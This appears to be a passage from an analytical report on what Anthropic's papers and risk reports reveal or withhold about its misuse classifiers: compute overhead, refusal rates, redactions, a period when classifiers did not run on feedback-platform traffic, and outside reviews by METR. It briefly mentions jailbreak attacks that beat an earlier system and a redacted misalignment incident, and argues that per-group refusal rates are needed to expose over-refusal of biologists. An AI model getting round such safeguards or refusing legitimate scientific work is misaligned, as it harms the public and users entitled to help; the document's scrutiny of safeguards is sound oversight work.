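The suffix probe's 3% overhead is less sensitive because it depends mainly on prompt length. The team's published question for its retrained-layer method is about 90 words, or perhaps 120 tokens. If the suffix probe's question is similar, 3% overhead implies prompts of about 4,000 tokens. At the 2025 traffic sample's average of 19,323 tokens, the overhead would be 0.6%. The team may have assumed shorter prompts or chosen a cautious round number.

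### What the papers can't reveal

Four quantities remain out of reach, however carefully one reads the papers:

| Quantity | What Anthropic publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter counts | Ratios between some models | The size of any one of them |
| True cost per token | List prices and relative compute | The markup in the prices, and a unit for the compute |
| Profit margin on each model | List prices | The true cost per token |
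| Total traffic | Shares of queries refused and escalated | The number of queries behind any share |

Outsiders could fill each gap if the right number were published. For example, if Anthropic announced that its production-grade system refused 40,000 queries a day, they could use the 0.05% refusal rate to calculate that it received 80 million queries a day. A company that wants to keep its traffic secret therefore has to publish rates without counts, even though the counts would show how many people its safeguards affect.

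### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Anthropic withholds some details for system security and commercial confidentiality. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of safety goals, explains that the public version has redactions to protect "sensitive IP" and to avoid telling threat actors too much about current protections.

Security is a good reason to withhold a classifier's weights and the list of disguises in its training data. But knowing a guard model's parameter count or its share of compute would hardly help anyone write a jailbreak. Anthropic has already published information that seems more useful to attackers, including the instructions it wraps around conversations and a description of two kinds of attack that beat its previous system.

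Secrecy can also weaken a safety test. If testers don't know how a classifier works and its design later leaks, real attackers will know more than the testers did. Good testing therefore requires telling at least some testers how the system works, as OpenAI did with the UK AI Security Institute.

The commercial reason better explains why the compute figures are missing. Claude Haiku 4.5's list price was a third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If Anthropic revealed, for example, that a Haiku classifier uses a tenth of Sonnet's compute per token, customers would learn that they pay about three times as much per unit of compute for Haiku as for Sonnet. They might ask for a discount, and a competitor would know where it could undercut Anthropic.

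This is a real drawback for the company, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Anthropic could publish the production-grade system's overhead for each Claude model as a range, such as 1% to 3%, which would reveal little about its margins. Neither reason explains why the company doesn't publish refusal rates for chemists and biologists, since these would reveal nothing about a model's design and wouldn't help an attacker much. More likely, nobody has measured these rates well or they would look bad.

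Other developers lose useful information too. They can calculate how much compute a retrained layer would use on their own model without Anthropic's figure, but they can't tell how large a classifier must be in absolute terms. A model's ability to recognise disguised chemistry probably depends on its own size, not on its size relative to the model it guards. A classifier a quarter of the guarded model's size may work well if it has 25 billion parameters and badly if it has 2 billion.

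Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it will keep classifier guards at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders can't run the initial classifiers, and they can't directly compare results from the red-teaming campaigns, which used different questions, rewards and guarded models. They therefore have to take Anthropic's word that later systems meet this standard.

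### Redactions that readers can see

A research paper can omit a number without disclosing the omission. Anthropic follows stricter rules for its risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the scope and transparency of its redactions. Under the scaling policy then in force, Anthropic may redact material for reasons including legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

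Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers cannot tell what the redacted appendix covers.

Readers could infer more from the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Anthropic published the model's review, which includes the objection that the company fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about model alignment when it could have published a more abstract version. As the review also acknowledges, an AI model is an unusual judge of its maker's report on AI models. But readers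 learned from it that the incident existed and that the decision to withhold it was open to dispute.

The same report disclosed a failure that nobody could have inferred from the research papers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and staff read the most suspicious ones and found no clearly concerning misuse.

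The 0.05% refusal rate comes from December 2025 traffic, which falls within those eleven months. The gap doesn't make that figure wrong, because the figure covers a different stream of traffic. But an outsider who knew the classifiers' exact size, compute overhead and error rate would still not have known that one route to the models bypassed them. Anthropic also missed it in its February risk report.

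#### What outside reviewers may publish

Outside reviewers can read the redacted text and judge whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic showed METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, its full *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of the February report that includes five passages missing from the public version.

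The terms of such a review affect how much weight it deserves. METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. However, they call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They also did not review the section on chemical and biological weapons, which the misuse classifiers target.

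Anthropic's policy describes a fuller review, in which outsiders assess the report's reasoning and whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests and the public's. The policy requires this review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers models that have crossed a high threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, can also request one. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

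Even a full review would not fill the gaps in the classifier papers, because the policy forbids reviewers to disclose proprietary details "such as model architecture, cost, or size". But a reviewer could help outsiders decide whether to trust a figure by checking the calculation without publishing the numbers used in it. Anthropic could, for example, let METR check how it calculated "roughly 1%" and report publicly whether the figure was fair for the models most customers use.

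### What a fair comparison would need

Readers would need a common baseline to compare classifier compute across companies. Each company could report its classifiers' compute as a percentage of the guarded model's, naming the model and listing the harms covered. Otherwise, a company could report a lower percentage by choosing a model that uses more compute or by guarding against fewer harms.

The reader would also need the mix of prompt and reply tokens, or separate overheads for each. For example, a safeguard might add 2% to the compute for reading prompts and 10% to the compute for writing replies. If reading accounts for 90% of a service's compute, the total overhead is 2.8%. If it accounts for half, the overhead is 6%. With the two figures, customers could calculate the overhead for their own mix, and the company wouldn't have to reveal its average mix.

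Refusal rates by user group matter at least as much. Consider two invented companies, each of which gets 0.5% of its queries from biologists:

| | Biologists' queries refused | Other queries refused | All queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5% | 0.02% | 0.045% |
| Company B | 1% | 0.05% | 0.055% |

Company A has the lower overall refusal rate, but it refuses biologists five times as often as Company B does. Company B is therefore the better choice for a biologist, who could learn this only if both companies published the first column.
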